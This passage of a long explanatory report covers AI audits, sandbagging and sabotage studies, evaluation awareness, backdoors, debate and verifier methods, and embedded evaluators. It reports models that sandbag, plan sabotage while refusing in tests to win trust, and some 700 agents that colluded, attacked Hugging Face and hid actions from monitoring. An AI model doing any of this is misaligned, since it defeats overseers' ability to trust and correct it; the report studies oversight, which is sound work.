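The auditor's success also depended heavily on how the team had trained the test model. Averaged over all the tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3% of attempts on document-trained models with weaker concealment training, but in only 22.2% on conversation-trained models with stronger concealment training. On those hardest models, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

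The bookkeeping agent that leaks files only when a stranger offers money most resembles the model that praises Anthropic's researchers, since both behave normally until they meet a certain kind of person. The auditor rarely found the praise through ordinary chat. When it had the model write the user's messages, with a helper, the model invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the auditor then tested how the model treated them. This succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another, both with the weaker concealment training.

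### Telling guilty models from innocent ones

Every model in AuditBench has a hidden behavior, so the results don't show how often an auditor would wrongly flag a model without one. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game at the UK AI Security Institute that included innocent models. Two of the five models were sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test of ability. The other three could have odd behaviors designed to mislead the auditors.

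The auditors examined five models, two of which were sandbagging. After 160 hours, they had identified one of the two, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three of the remaining models. They then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models, which revealed the one they had missed. They still classified only two of the five correctly, slightly worse than chance. Taylor and colleagues warn that the study can't establish a detection rate because it had only one team of auditors and so few models. Models directly trained to deceive may also be harder to catch than models that start sandbagging without anyone intending it.

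Auditors did much better when the models weren't trained to hide their goals. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data. A researcher received reports on these three models and two that weren't trained to sabotage, based on about 2,100 test conversations that Petri had generated. Within two hours, he correctly identified which models were saboteurs. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for each of the other two.

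Petri's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual conversations almost always recorded the sabotage, but this evidence got lost when the program summarised thousands of them. The researcher found it by reading the conversations with the worst scores. Catching all three is also weak evidence of a high detection rate, since an auditor who catches half of all saboteurs would catch three in a row one time in eight.

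### Goals that nobody planted

A goal that arises by itself during training could be harder to find than a planted one. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small, recognisable part of its internals. A goal that developed gradually throughout training might be spread more widely.

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether tools that had helped with planted behaviours also help with natural ones. They collected thousands of unexpected behaviours, mostly from real users' prompts. For instance, Google's Gemma model misstated the range of a small random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake only once in 30 attempts, so the misleading names evidently caused most of the errors.

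An AI agent then had to predict whether such changes to a prompt would alter a model's behaviour. Three tools for reading the model's internals, including sparse autoencoders, did not improve its predictions over reading the conversation alone. Karvonen and colleagues think planted behaviours are easier to uncover because they show up as something that doesn't belong in the conversation, such as a secret word. The cause of a natural behaviour is usually already in the prompt. The tools often detected both the cause and the behaviour, but almost never the link between them.

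Changing the prompt and observing the result worked better and cost $1 to $2 per investigation. But somebody has to notice a behaviour before investigating its cause, and a hidden goal may not produce any noticeable behaviour. The study also dealt mostly with mistakes and quirks, so it is only indirect evidence about goals.

Results vary even among planted behaviours. *How to train your model organism* (2026) found that one internal tool revealed less about a planted gender bias in models that had kept more of the original model's conversational quality. This suggests that the tools would be weakest on the models that seem most normal. But Anthropic's agents have found unplanted behaviour in Claude models before release, including a tendency to drift into what the company called "spiritual bliss". Audits can therefore find unplanted behaviours that are conspicuous enough, but their success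 rate on unplanted goals that a model conceals is unknown.

### What auditors need access to

Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access, which lets an auditor send inputs and see outputs, isn't enough for a rigorous audit. With white-box access, the auditor can also examine the model's weights and internal computations. A company can also provide the training data, permission to train the model, or details of how customers use it.

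The games mostly support Casper's argument. In Anthropic's game, the team without the weights and training data failed, and Taylor's auditors found the second sandbagging model only when they could train it. AuditBench's results fit the argument less well, because its three best tools don't read the model's internals. But auditors couldn't use those tools if a company offered them only its public chat service, because the tools need further access, such as the ability to write the beginning of the model's answer.

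Details of everyday use help auditors write realistic tests. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave Petri real instructions, tool descriptions and program code. This raised the score for how well Petri's test conversations passed for real ones from 4.6% to 32.8%.

Outsiders often have less access to a model than the company's own auditors do. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, have tested each other's leading public models. The small-firm owner could expect even less access from a company that wants to protect its model. She would depend on an auditor with more access, and would need to know who employs that auditor. Enclaves that run an audit without revealing the model's weights could make companies more willing to allow audits.

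### Models that recognise a test

Realism matters because a model may recognize that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a total of 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them to identify which were tests. They scored each model by the probability that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than that company's older ones.

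These scores measure what models can recognise when asked. Other figures suggest how often they recognise tests unprompted. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites company reports that found internal signs of test recognition in about 26% of the problems in a programming benchmark and 16% of a test of destructive behaviour. The rate in real conversations with Claude was under 1%. In about 9% of the transcripts from one audit, Claude Opus 4.7 said that it might be in a test. Counting such remarks gives only a lower limit on how often a model recognises a test, because it can do so without saying so.

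Evidence is mixed on how much a model's behaviour changes when it recognises that it is being tested. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which Anthropic adjusted Claude Sonnet 4.5's internals to suppress its remarks about being tested. In some cases the model then became more likely to take harmful actions, so its good behaviour in the unmodified tests had partly depended on recognising them. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which models' statements that they were in a test had little effect on what they did. Li and colleagues add that a model can behave worse when it recognises a test, if it concludes that its actions have no real consequences.

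One of the saboteurs in the game by Treutlein and colleagues shows how a model that recognises a possible test could mislead an auditor. Faced with an unauthorised order, it wrote in its reasoning that it had a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic. Before refusing, it considered that the order might be a test, and that refusing would build trust and give it more freedom for sabotage later. An auditor who saw only the refusal would have counted it as good behaviour.

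Suppose the bookkeeping agent would sell the customer files, but recognises 80% of tests and behaves well in those. A single test in which a stranger offers it money would catch it 20% of the time. If it recognised each test independently of the others, ten tests would catch it 89% of the time. But tests by one auditor tend to share a style, and if the agent recognises that style, it may recognise all ten. More tests of the same kind would then add almost nothing. At least one outside evaluator has already declined to give a verdict on a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the tests.

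### A limit from cryptography

Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that some planted behaviours are beyond any practical audit. A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret signal. The first of their two main results is that, if unforgeable digital signatures exist, a dishonest developer can give any machine-learning model a backdoor that no examiner could find in a realistic amount of time by sending inputs and looking at the outputs. Much of online security relies on the same assumption about signatures.

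The second result is that even examiners who can also see the weights and the training data can't detect certain backdoors. It covers only some specific learning methods, which are much simpler than those behind large language models. In the proof, the developer follows the prescribed training method on the prescribed data and cheats only in choosing the random numbers. This form of cheating wouldn't work if a trusted outsider supplied those numbers.

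Both results concern a developer who plants a backdoor on purpose. They mean that a clean black-box audit can never guarantee that a dishonest company's model is safe. They give no reason to think that ordinary training produces undetectable goals by accident, and they don't imply that auditors will miss a backdoor planted by someone less skilled.

An auditor may be able to remove a behaviour without detecting it. When Taylor and colleagues trained their sandbagging models on a single correct answer to a test question, all of them returned to full performance. The same training sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been. But an auditor who only wants to measure full ability can train every model this way without needing to know which were sandbagging.

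The fix worked only when the training example came from the same kind of task as the test. To remove a tendency to sell customer files, for example, an auditor would first have to think of a situation in which the model might sell them. The team also cautions that its artificial models may be easier to fix than models with goals of their own.

### What a clean audit is worth

The owner needs to be 90.9% confident that the bookkeeping agent will keep its promise, and she starts at 80%. At that rate, 200 of every 1,000 agents offered to her would be dishonest. Suppose that these are as hard to catch as the average AuditBench model, and that the auditor never accuses an honest agent. Using ordinary chat, the auditor would catch 71 of the dishonest agents (35.5%) and pass the other 129. A pass would then raise the owner's confidence to 800/929, or 86.1%, so she should still refuse the agent.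 With the best tool, 84 dishonest agents would pass, and a pass would raise her confidence to 90.5%, just below the 90.9% she needs. If the dishonest agents were as hard to catch as the hardest AuditBench models, a pass would raise her confidence to only about 84%.

Real audits could do better or worse than those in AuditBench. The auditor there was a small model, and a stronger one working with a human would probably catch more. But it also had ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right, whereas a real auditor has to decide which suspicions to believe and will sometimes accuse an honest agent. Dishonest agents that recognise tests would also pass more often.

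A clean audit that is too weak on its own can still be useful alongside other protections. If a contract limited the owner's possible loss to $50,000, she would need to be only 83.3% confident. Her starting confidence of 80% would still be too low, but her 86.1% after a clean audit with ordinary chat would be enough.

An AI agent auditing the bookkeeping agent would need the same access as a human auditor, and the company would have the same reasons to refuse it. AI agents also haven't proved to be better auditors so far. Three of four human teams found the hidden goal in Anthropic's game, while Anthropic's agent found it in 13% of attempts. That agent is from 2025. Newer ones would probably do better, but the bookkeeping agent's owner could hire those too.

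## Verifier models that check a stronger model's claims

An owner who hires an AI auditor has to trust that auditor instead of the bookkeeping agent. A small, well-tested auditor would be easier to trust than a powerful new one, but a capable model could also fool it more easily. Researchers have therefore looked for ways for a weak, trusted verifier to get reliable answers from a strong, untrusted prover.

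### Interactive proofs

An interactive proof is an exchange of questions and answers that lets a weak verifier check the claim of a much stronger prover. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced the idea in the 1980s. An honest prover must be able to convince the verifier of any true claim, a property called completeness. The exchange must also be sound, meaning that no prover, however clever, is likely to convince the verifier of a false claim.

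Suppose a colour-blind man has two balls that look the same to him, and a friend claims that one is red and the other green. The man hides the balls behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether he swapped them. If the colours differ, the friend always knows. If they are the same, the friend can only guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million. After 20 right answers, the man can therefore be almost certain that the colours differ, even though he cannot see the difference. The sumcheck protocol behind cryptographic proofs of inference also relies on random questions that a liar cannot prepare for.

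### Two provers who disagree

Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum developed refereed delegation in the early 2010s. A customer gives the same computation to two companies, at least one of which is honest, though she doesn't know which. If their results match, she accepts the result. If they differ, a referee finds the first step where they disagree and recalculates only that step. The customer's own computer can be the referee.

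Suppose the computation has 1,048,576 steps (2²⁰) and the dishonest company's calculation goes wrong at step 700,000.

1. Each company fixes a record of its calculation in a hash tree. Every entry includes a hash of all earlier results, so if two entries match, everything before them matches too.
2. The referee asks both companies for entry 524,288, the halfway point. The entries match, so the error comes later.
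3. The referee asks for entry 786,432, halfway through the remaining stretch. The entries differ, so the error lies between these two points.
4. The referee keeps halving the stretch. After 20 rounds, the companies agree on entry 699,999 and disagree on entry 700,000.
5. The referee calculates step 700,000 from the inputs that both companies accept, and rejects the company that got it wrong.

A computation of a billion steps would take 30 rounds. Anchuri and colleagues apply the method to AI inference, where each step calculates the value of one unit in the network. In the last round, the companies reveal that unit's inputs and weights, and the referee checks the weights against the model's published fingerprint. Both companies need the full model, so the method suits models with public weights. Running the model twice roughly doubles the computation, but this is still far less than a full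 cryptographic proof requires.

The two companies must get exactly the same result when both are honest. *Verde* (2025), which adapts refereed delegation to training neural networks, therefore needs software that makes different hardware produce identical results. The method also fails if the companies collude. *Specular* (2022), a design for blockchains, explains that the customer assumes one of the two servers is honest, so she immediately accepts any result they agree on. If they agree on a false result, nobody checks it. Competition can make collusion less likely, and *Refereed Learning* (2025) mentions a commercial system that uses one of these protocols to encourage competing provers to tell the truth.

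Refereed delegation establishes what a fixed computation produces. But the owner may want to know whether a tax return is correct or a piece of code is safe, and there is no agreed procedure for answering those questions.

### Models that learn to give checkable answers

One approach is to train a model to supply a proof with each answer. In 2024 Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Guy Rothblum did this for the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 84 and 30, the answer is 6, and the proof can be the equation 3 × 30 − 84 = 6. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 also divides this difference, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. The verifier only has to check the equation and confirm that 6 divides both numbers. A badly trained model may fail to find a proof, but it can't get the verifier to accept a wrong answer.

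Few answers can be checked by such a simple program, so other researchers train the verifier too. Lewis Hammond and Sam Adam-Day developed neural interactive proofs, a general framework in which a trusted verifier with limited computing power learns to question one or more untrusted provers. They tested it on comparing graphs and checking code.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained OpenAI models on school mathematics problems. They first trained a small verifier to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. They then rewarded a larger model for writing solutions that the verifier accepted. These had to be correct when the larger model's prompt told it to be "helpful" and incorrect when the prompt told it to be "sneaky". The team added these solutions to the next verifier's training data and repeated the cycle.

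For comparison, the team trained a model only to get the right answer. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions became hard to follow, and people who had 45 seconds to check each one made more mistakes. The helpful model trained in the game got more answers right than before training, and its solutions stayed as easy to check. However, it got fewer right than the model trained only for accuracy, a loss Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax.

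People also got worse at spotting the sneaky model's errors as training went on, although this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. Training worked when the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power. It became unstable at a ten-thousandth, and a verifier as large as the prover didn't become harder to fool. The team couldn't tell whether these two failures came from a real limit or from poor training settings.

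*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) uses one model to solve the problem and another to rewrite the solution in a form that a verifier can check. This approach kept the original accuracy, but the authors have yet to measure how much it helps human checkers.

These trained verifiers lack the guarantee of an interactive proof. They have resisted the attacks researchers tried in experiments, but a new kind of prover might still fool them. Training also requires problems with known answers, and a question like whether an agent will delete a customer's files in December has no known answer.

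### Debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to judge claims without known answers. Two strong models argue for opposing answers, and a weaker judge, a person or a model, picks the winner. The proposal assumes that refuting a lie is easier than lying convincingly. Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which the judge hears from a single adviser. An owner who reads only the company's case for its agent is in a similar position to the judge in consultancy.

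In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model answer programming and logic problems. Another copy of that model, the critic, said whether it agreed with the answer. Both copies gave their reasons, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. The last column of the table shows how much the critic improved the judge's score, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers.

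| Strong model | Judge | Problems the strong model solves alone | Problems the judge solves alone | Change in the judge's score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

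These results depended on whether the critic could tell correct answers from incorrect ones better than the judge could, and on whether the judge checked the critic's objections. The difference in problem-solving ability doesn't explain them. In the two pairings without a clear gain, the critic was no better than the judge at judging answers, and the judge often summarised the objections instead of checking them. This explanation is tentative because there were only five pairings. In the three successful pairings, the critic lowered the judge's false-pass rate by 7.3 to 10 points. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so an owner could get most of the benefit from a single critique.

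A company could also train its model to win a particular judge's approval. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a fixed, weaker judge. Without a critic, the judge approved more and more answers while the model's accuracy fell. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer and raised the model's best accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%. Training on the true answers gave 77.3%.

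The critic also learned to exploit the judge by writing at length. With no length limit, it won almost every case this way, so the team capped its criticisms at 150 words. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably produce such exploitation unless researchers restrict the debaters. They also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which the model became more accurate but the critic fooled the judge with false objections.

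### People as judges

Debate can also help people judge claims. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people's accuracy in judging claims about COVID-19 rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, but fell from 62.8% to 58.7% with a single adviser who disagreed with what they already believed.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, studied 507 people's judgements on unfamiliar scientific and technical topics. About half of the participants started with a false belief about their topic, and copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser made no significant difference. The improvement is substantial, but the result is still close to the 50% expected from guessing. Combining several people's votes, weighted by confidence, raised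 accuracy to 65.3%, but discussion after the debate brought no further improvement.

Weaker AI judges had mixed results. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from about 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. A small Gemma model fell from 72% to 48%. Most of the models were far more accurate than the human participants before the debate began, perhaps because the models had learned about the topics in training. The results therefore don't mean that people judge better than AI models, despite the paper's title.

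Rhetoric can mislead people even when somebody argues the other side. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people read AI debates about who was guilty in detective stories. In some debates, one side used jargon, flawed logic, extra length or repeated appeals to early information. These tactics shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side using them, whether or not it was right. The team tested only tactics that had already swayed at least one AI judge, so the average tactic may be less effective, but a dishonest company could select its arguments in the same way.

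Suppose the owner could judge agents' promises as accurately as Carro's participants judged their topics, and made both kinds of error equally often. At 57.6% accuracy, she would pass 461 honest agents and 85 dishonest ones out of her 1,000 offers. A pass would raise her confidence that an agent is honest to 84.5%, below the 90.9% she needs. Even the 65.3% accuracy of the combined votes would raise it to only 88.3%. When participants were at least 85% confident, they were right 75% of the time. That accuracy would raise her confidence to 92.3%, which is enough, but participants were that confident in only 28% of the judgements.

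### A neutral model that sees both sides' secrets

Some disagreements depend on information that neither side wants to reveal. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues proposed in 2025 that a capable model could act as a trusted third party. It would read both sides' secrets, report only what they had agreed to disclose, and keep nothing afterwards. Cryptographic methods can already compute some answers from private data, but they become impractical for questions that require reading and judgement.

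For example, the bookkeeping company may refuse to show its agent's instructions, and the owner may not want to reveal her customer list before signing. A neutral model could read both and report whether the instructions would allow anyone to contact her customers. One yes-or-no answer reveals little, but many together could reveal most of a secret, so the parties would have to limit the questions.

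The model could run in an enclave, but hidden text in the company's instructions could steer its verdict, as it could with a model that audits secret code. Unlike a cryptographic protocol, a language model has no proven limit on how often it will be wrong. The parties might accept that risk if their only alternative was a human mediator who could remember and repeat what they disclosed.

### A far more capable arbiter

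More ambitiously, AI agents that can't understand each other could together build a far more capable system and ask it which of them will keep their promises. If several agents with similar abilities built it, none of them could easily bias it in secret. The system would only have to report whether an agent meant what it had promised, not punish anyone.

Such an arbiter could be expensive, because it would have to improve whenever the agents did. The agents would pay for it only if the bargains it made possible were worth more than it cost. Nobody knows how much more capable than the agents it would need to be. People have about 86 billion neurons but still can't fully predict the behaviour of a worm with 302. This comparison may be too pessimistic, since researchers have a map of the worm's connections but not their strengths, whereas the arbiter could have an agent's complete weights. The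 arbiter might also have to judge agents by their history and by small inconsistencies in their behaviour.

Agents could get some of the same benefit without a central arbiter. If agents A and B share many components and B has dealt with agent C for years, B could vouch for A to C and for C to A. Such a network could form with little effort, but every link depends on the honesty of the agent vouching.

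The owner would find the arbiter harder to trust than the agents that built it would, because she couldn't inspect it and probably didn't help build it. A capable agent may mislead a weaker verifier, but a stronger verifier could mislead the owner. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and became less accurate as a result. Debate doesn't fully remove this problem. Elasky and colleagues cite *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), which compared debate with three other games. Debate worked best for a given difference in ability, but all four worked less well as the supervised model grew stronger.

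An interactive proof avoids the dilemma because its soundness doesn't depend on how capable the prover is, but it works only for precisely stated claims. For other claims, the owner can set strong models against each other or ask several for a verdict. Their answers are more useful if the models make different mistakes and don't collude against her.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

Model judges often fail on the same cases. Several teams have estimated how many independent judges would provide as much information as a given panel:

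| Study | Panel | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 10 judges from five open models | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 1.4 |
| Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 9 models from seven families | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* (2026) | 21 judge configurations | 2.6 |

The three leading models in the second row were each right 91% to 93% of the time on a standard test, but they made errors together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. So if one approves a false claim, asking another is a much weaker safeguard than their individual accuracy suggests. In Kohli's study, the majority vote of nine judges was right 72.0% of the time, barely more than the best single judge at 71.8%. A majority vote of independent judges with the same error rates would have been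 right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong in about one case in eleven.

Choosing models from different companies does not always make their errors less correlated. Errors had a correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between Google's Gemini models, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical errors. However, *SynthAVE*, which tested judges of product data, found a correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them. Hossain and colleagues got much more independent judgements by mixing leading models with weaker open ones, whose errors had a correlation of only 0.07. But the weaker models made more mistakes, so the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone.

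*SLMJury* (2026) tested smaller models as judges and found that the best panel of three beat the best single judge by only 0.06 percentage points. Letting judges discuss a case can make their verdicts worse. When Carro and colleagues used seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in a correct minority switched to the wrong answer more often than judges in an incorrect minority switched to the right one. With seven judges that used different models and personas, the pattern reversed, and discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%.

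Judges may also prefer answers like their own. Elasky and colleagues cite research that found this bias in language models, as well as biases toward longer answers and answers in a particular position. If the owner's verifier runs on the same model as the bookkeeping agent, it might miss the same errors as the agent and also find the agent's explanations unusually convincing. She could ask which model the agent uses and choose a different one, although the measurements above suggest this may not be enough.

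All these figures concern uncoordinated mistakes. Deliberate collusion could be worse, and the studies in the table didn't test for it. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* assumes that debaters will genuinely oppose each other. Kenton and colleagues encouraged this during training by giving the critic more reward whenever the other side got less. An owner who uses two already trained models can't set their incentives this way. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had helped one another even when it disadvantaged them, so a critic might also let another agent's false claim pass.

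The owner could test her verifiers on cases where she already knows the answer. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of such cases to measure how accurate judges are and which mistakes they share. This works well for accidental errors, but colluding models that recognised the test cases could answer them honestly and still approve each other's false claims afterwards.

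## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

A verifier, whether a model or a person, can judge only the evidence it gets, and AI companies show outsiders little of how they train and use their models. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside experts work on their premises, read training records and question staff. The companies call these experts embedded evaluators or embedded assessors.

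The promises followed an incident at OpenAI in July. The company was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through a particular flaw and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but about 700 of them joined forces and attacked Hugging Face. On 29 July OpenAI agreed to an investigation by two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

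### What METR and Redwood could establish

The agents found each other through a shared store of software packages, where they left messages by creating folders. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Many had started looking for a way to cheat because OpenAI had unknowingly given them an impossible task. Within hours they had worked out how the benchmark generated its flags, but they believed a scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained a flag improperly. OpenAI had set up no such check. The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

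To reconstruct this, the team used a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. To check how complete the transcripts were, the team picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. It concluded that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

The investigation would have been much weaker if it had ended after the first visit. OpenAI initially invited the team for two days and gave it about 285 transcripts that the company had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the team pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited it back twice, for six days in total, and shared 1,196 transcripts that it had selected more simply. The team did not learn until the third visit that "PHASEONE", which it had taken for a stage in one of the agents' projects, was the name of an agent. One agent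 with that name had organised much of the work.

The investigators couldn't examine all the evidence. About 95% of the attacking agents ran on an internal research model, which the investigators couldn't question because OpenAI had deactivated it. They could ask for data from OpenAI's systems but not retrieve it themselves. OpenAI also limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, although agents had used similar message boards in training since May and compromised more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. By 19 July, agents had administrator rights on the system that held the messages, and OpenAI didn't copy the messages until the next day. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents had altered the record but can't rule it out.

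The agreed questions also omitted much of what METR wanted to know. The Decoder reports that METR had called for such investigations to examine whether the agents would have done worse under other circumstances, which training had encouraged the behaviour, and whether the company's fixes would address the causes. METR acknowledged that this could take weeks or months. The investigators answered seven questions about what had happened and why, including one that OpenAI had added about the benchmark's role. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. California has since sued OpenAI, and its attorney general described the attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

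Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, too much for the team to read, so it gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that also ran about 5% of the attackers. These agents overlooked data and invented differences between sets of transcripts. One summarised an attacker's use of stolen credentials without making clear that the attacker had been deceptive. Wijk and colleagues caught some of these errors, expect that they missed others, and can't rule out that the analysing agents lied.

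METR took no payment from OpenAI, although it accepted free use of the model, worth about $400,000. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the report, and it allowed 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. The investigators say that, except where they noted it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also say they worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. This affected some of their editing decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

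### Deeper access, less publication

METR and Redwood were also examining how OpenAI monitors its own agents. Each organisation sent one researcher between 21 July and 11 August, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers could read internal code and documents and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI had them accompanied on site and kept their devices there.

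The evaluators found a way for agents to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitoring system. They also found that Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, might be able to escape its security restrictions and act with all the permissions of the person using it. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't checked the fixes.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary in October. The agreement barred the evaluators from independently saying what OpenAI had removed from that summary. The Hugging Face investigators had less access to OpenAI's systems but could publish far more. Companies have a reason to resist giving evaluators both greater access and more freedom to publish, because they fear evaluators will pass trade secrets to rivals. But if only the company knows about a flaw, customers benefit only if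 the company fixes it.

### Three promises in September

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He promised to bring independent evaluators into Anthropic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same at his company and to give the evaluators "employee-like access".

The case for letting evaluators in is that tests of a finished model through its public interface can miss risks that depend on how a company uses its models before release. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September paper from GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, recommended starting with how companies monitor their internal agents, what those agents have permission to do, and how well the models behave. It called for continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every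 three months, and a clear route for raising serious concerns.

OpenAI set out its own terms for safety assessors on 22 September. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company named four areas for assessment and seven principles, one of which gives it time to fix problems before evaluators publish them.

A week later President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the agreement was voluntary and covered internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. OpenAI describes its obligation under the accord as "independent assessments of our safety controls". A company could arrange such assessments without giving the assessors the same access as employees, so complying with the accord would not necessarily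 fulfil Altman's promise.

### Accenture at Anthropic

On 18 September, Anthropic announced the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says Faculty will test models and their safeguards, try to provoke bad behaviour, and assess alignment, meaning how well a model's conduct matches what its developers intend. Embedded evaluators are to have access comparable to an employee's. They can watch a model develop during training, follow decisions about its release, talk directly to staff and check whether Anthropic keeps its safety promises.

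Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this kind of work. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, though it says the money should eventually come from a shared fund or from governments. It also acknowledges that no standards exist yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, so the announcement doesn't settle who will decide what the public learns.

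On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what makes evaluators independent. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, the researchers said that AI companies should not own or control evaluators, and that evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies and accept no payment that depends on their findings.

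Accenture does not easily meet these conditions. It earns money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI, and it has other business with Anthropic. A damaging report could hurt both that business and demand for the products Accenture helps install. The direct payment doesn't break the letter's rule as long as Accenture gets the same amount whatever it finds. But an evaluator knows that the company paying it can decline to renew the contract.

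Anthropic defends the arrangement by arguing that the work is too urgent to wait for a better source of money. It presents Accenture's experience of how businesses use AI as an advantage. The arrangement isn't exclusive. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Anthropic promised to name further evaluators and expects AI companies to work with several at once. If another evaluator could examine the same evidence, it would be riskier for Accenture to leave out an awkward finding.

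Anthropic was also negotiating with METR, which would use its own funds. But critics, including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it accepts no money from AI companies or their executives.

### OpenAI's four evaluators

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations to work on different parts of its safety effort. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes the announcement. A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved at some stage of its training.

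| Evaluator | What it will assess | What it may see |
|---|---|---|
| **Apollo Research** | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems, some researchers |
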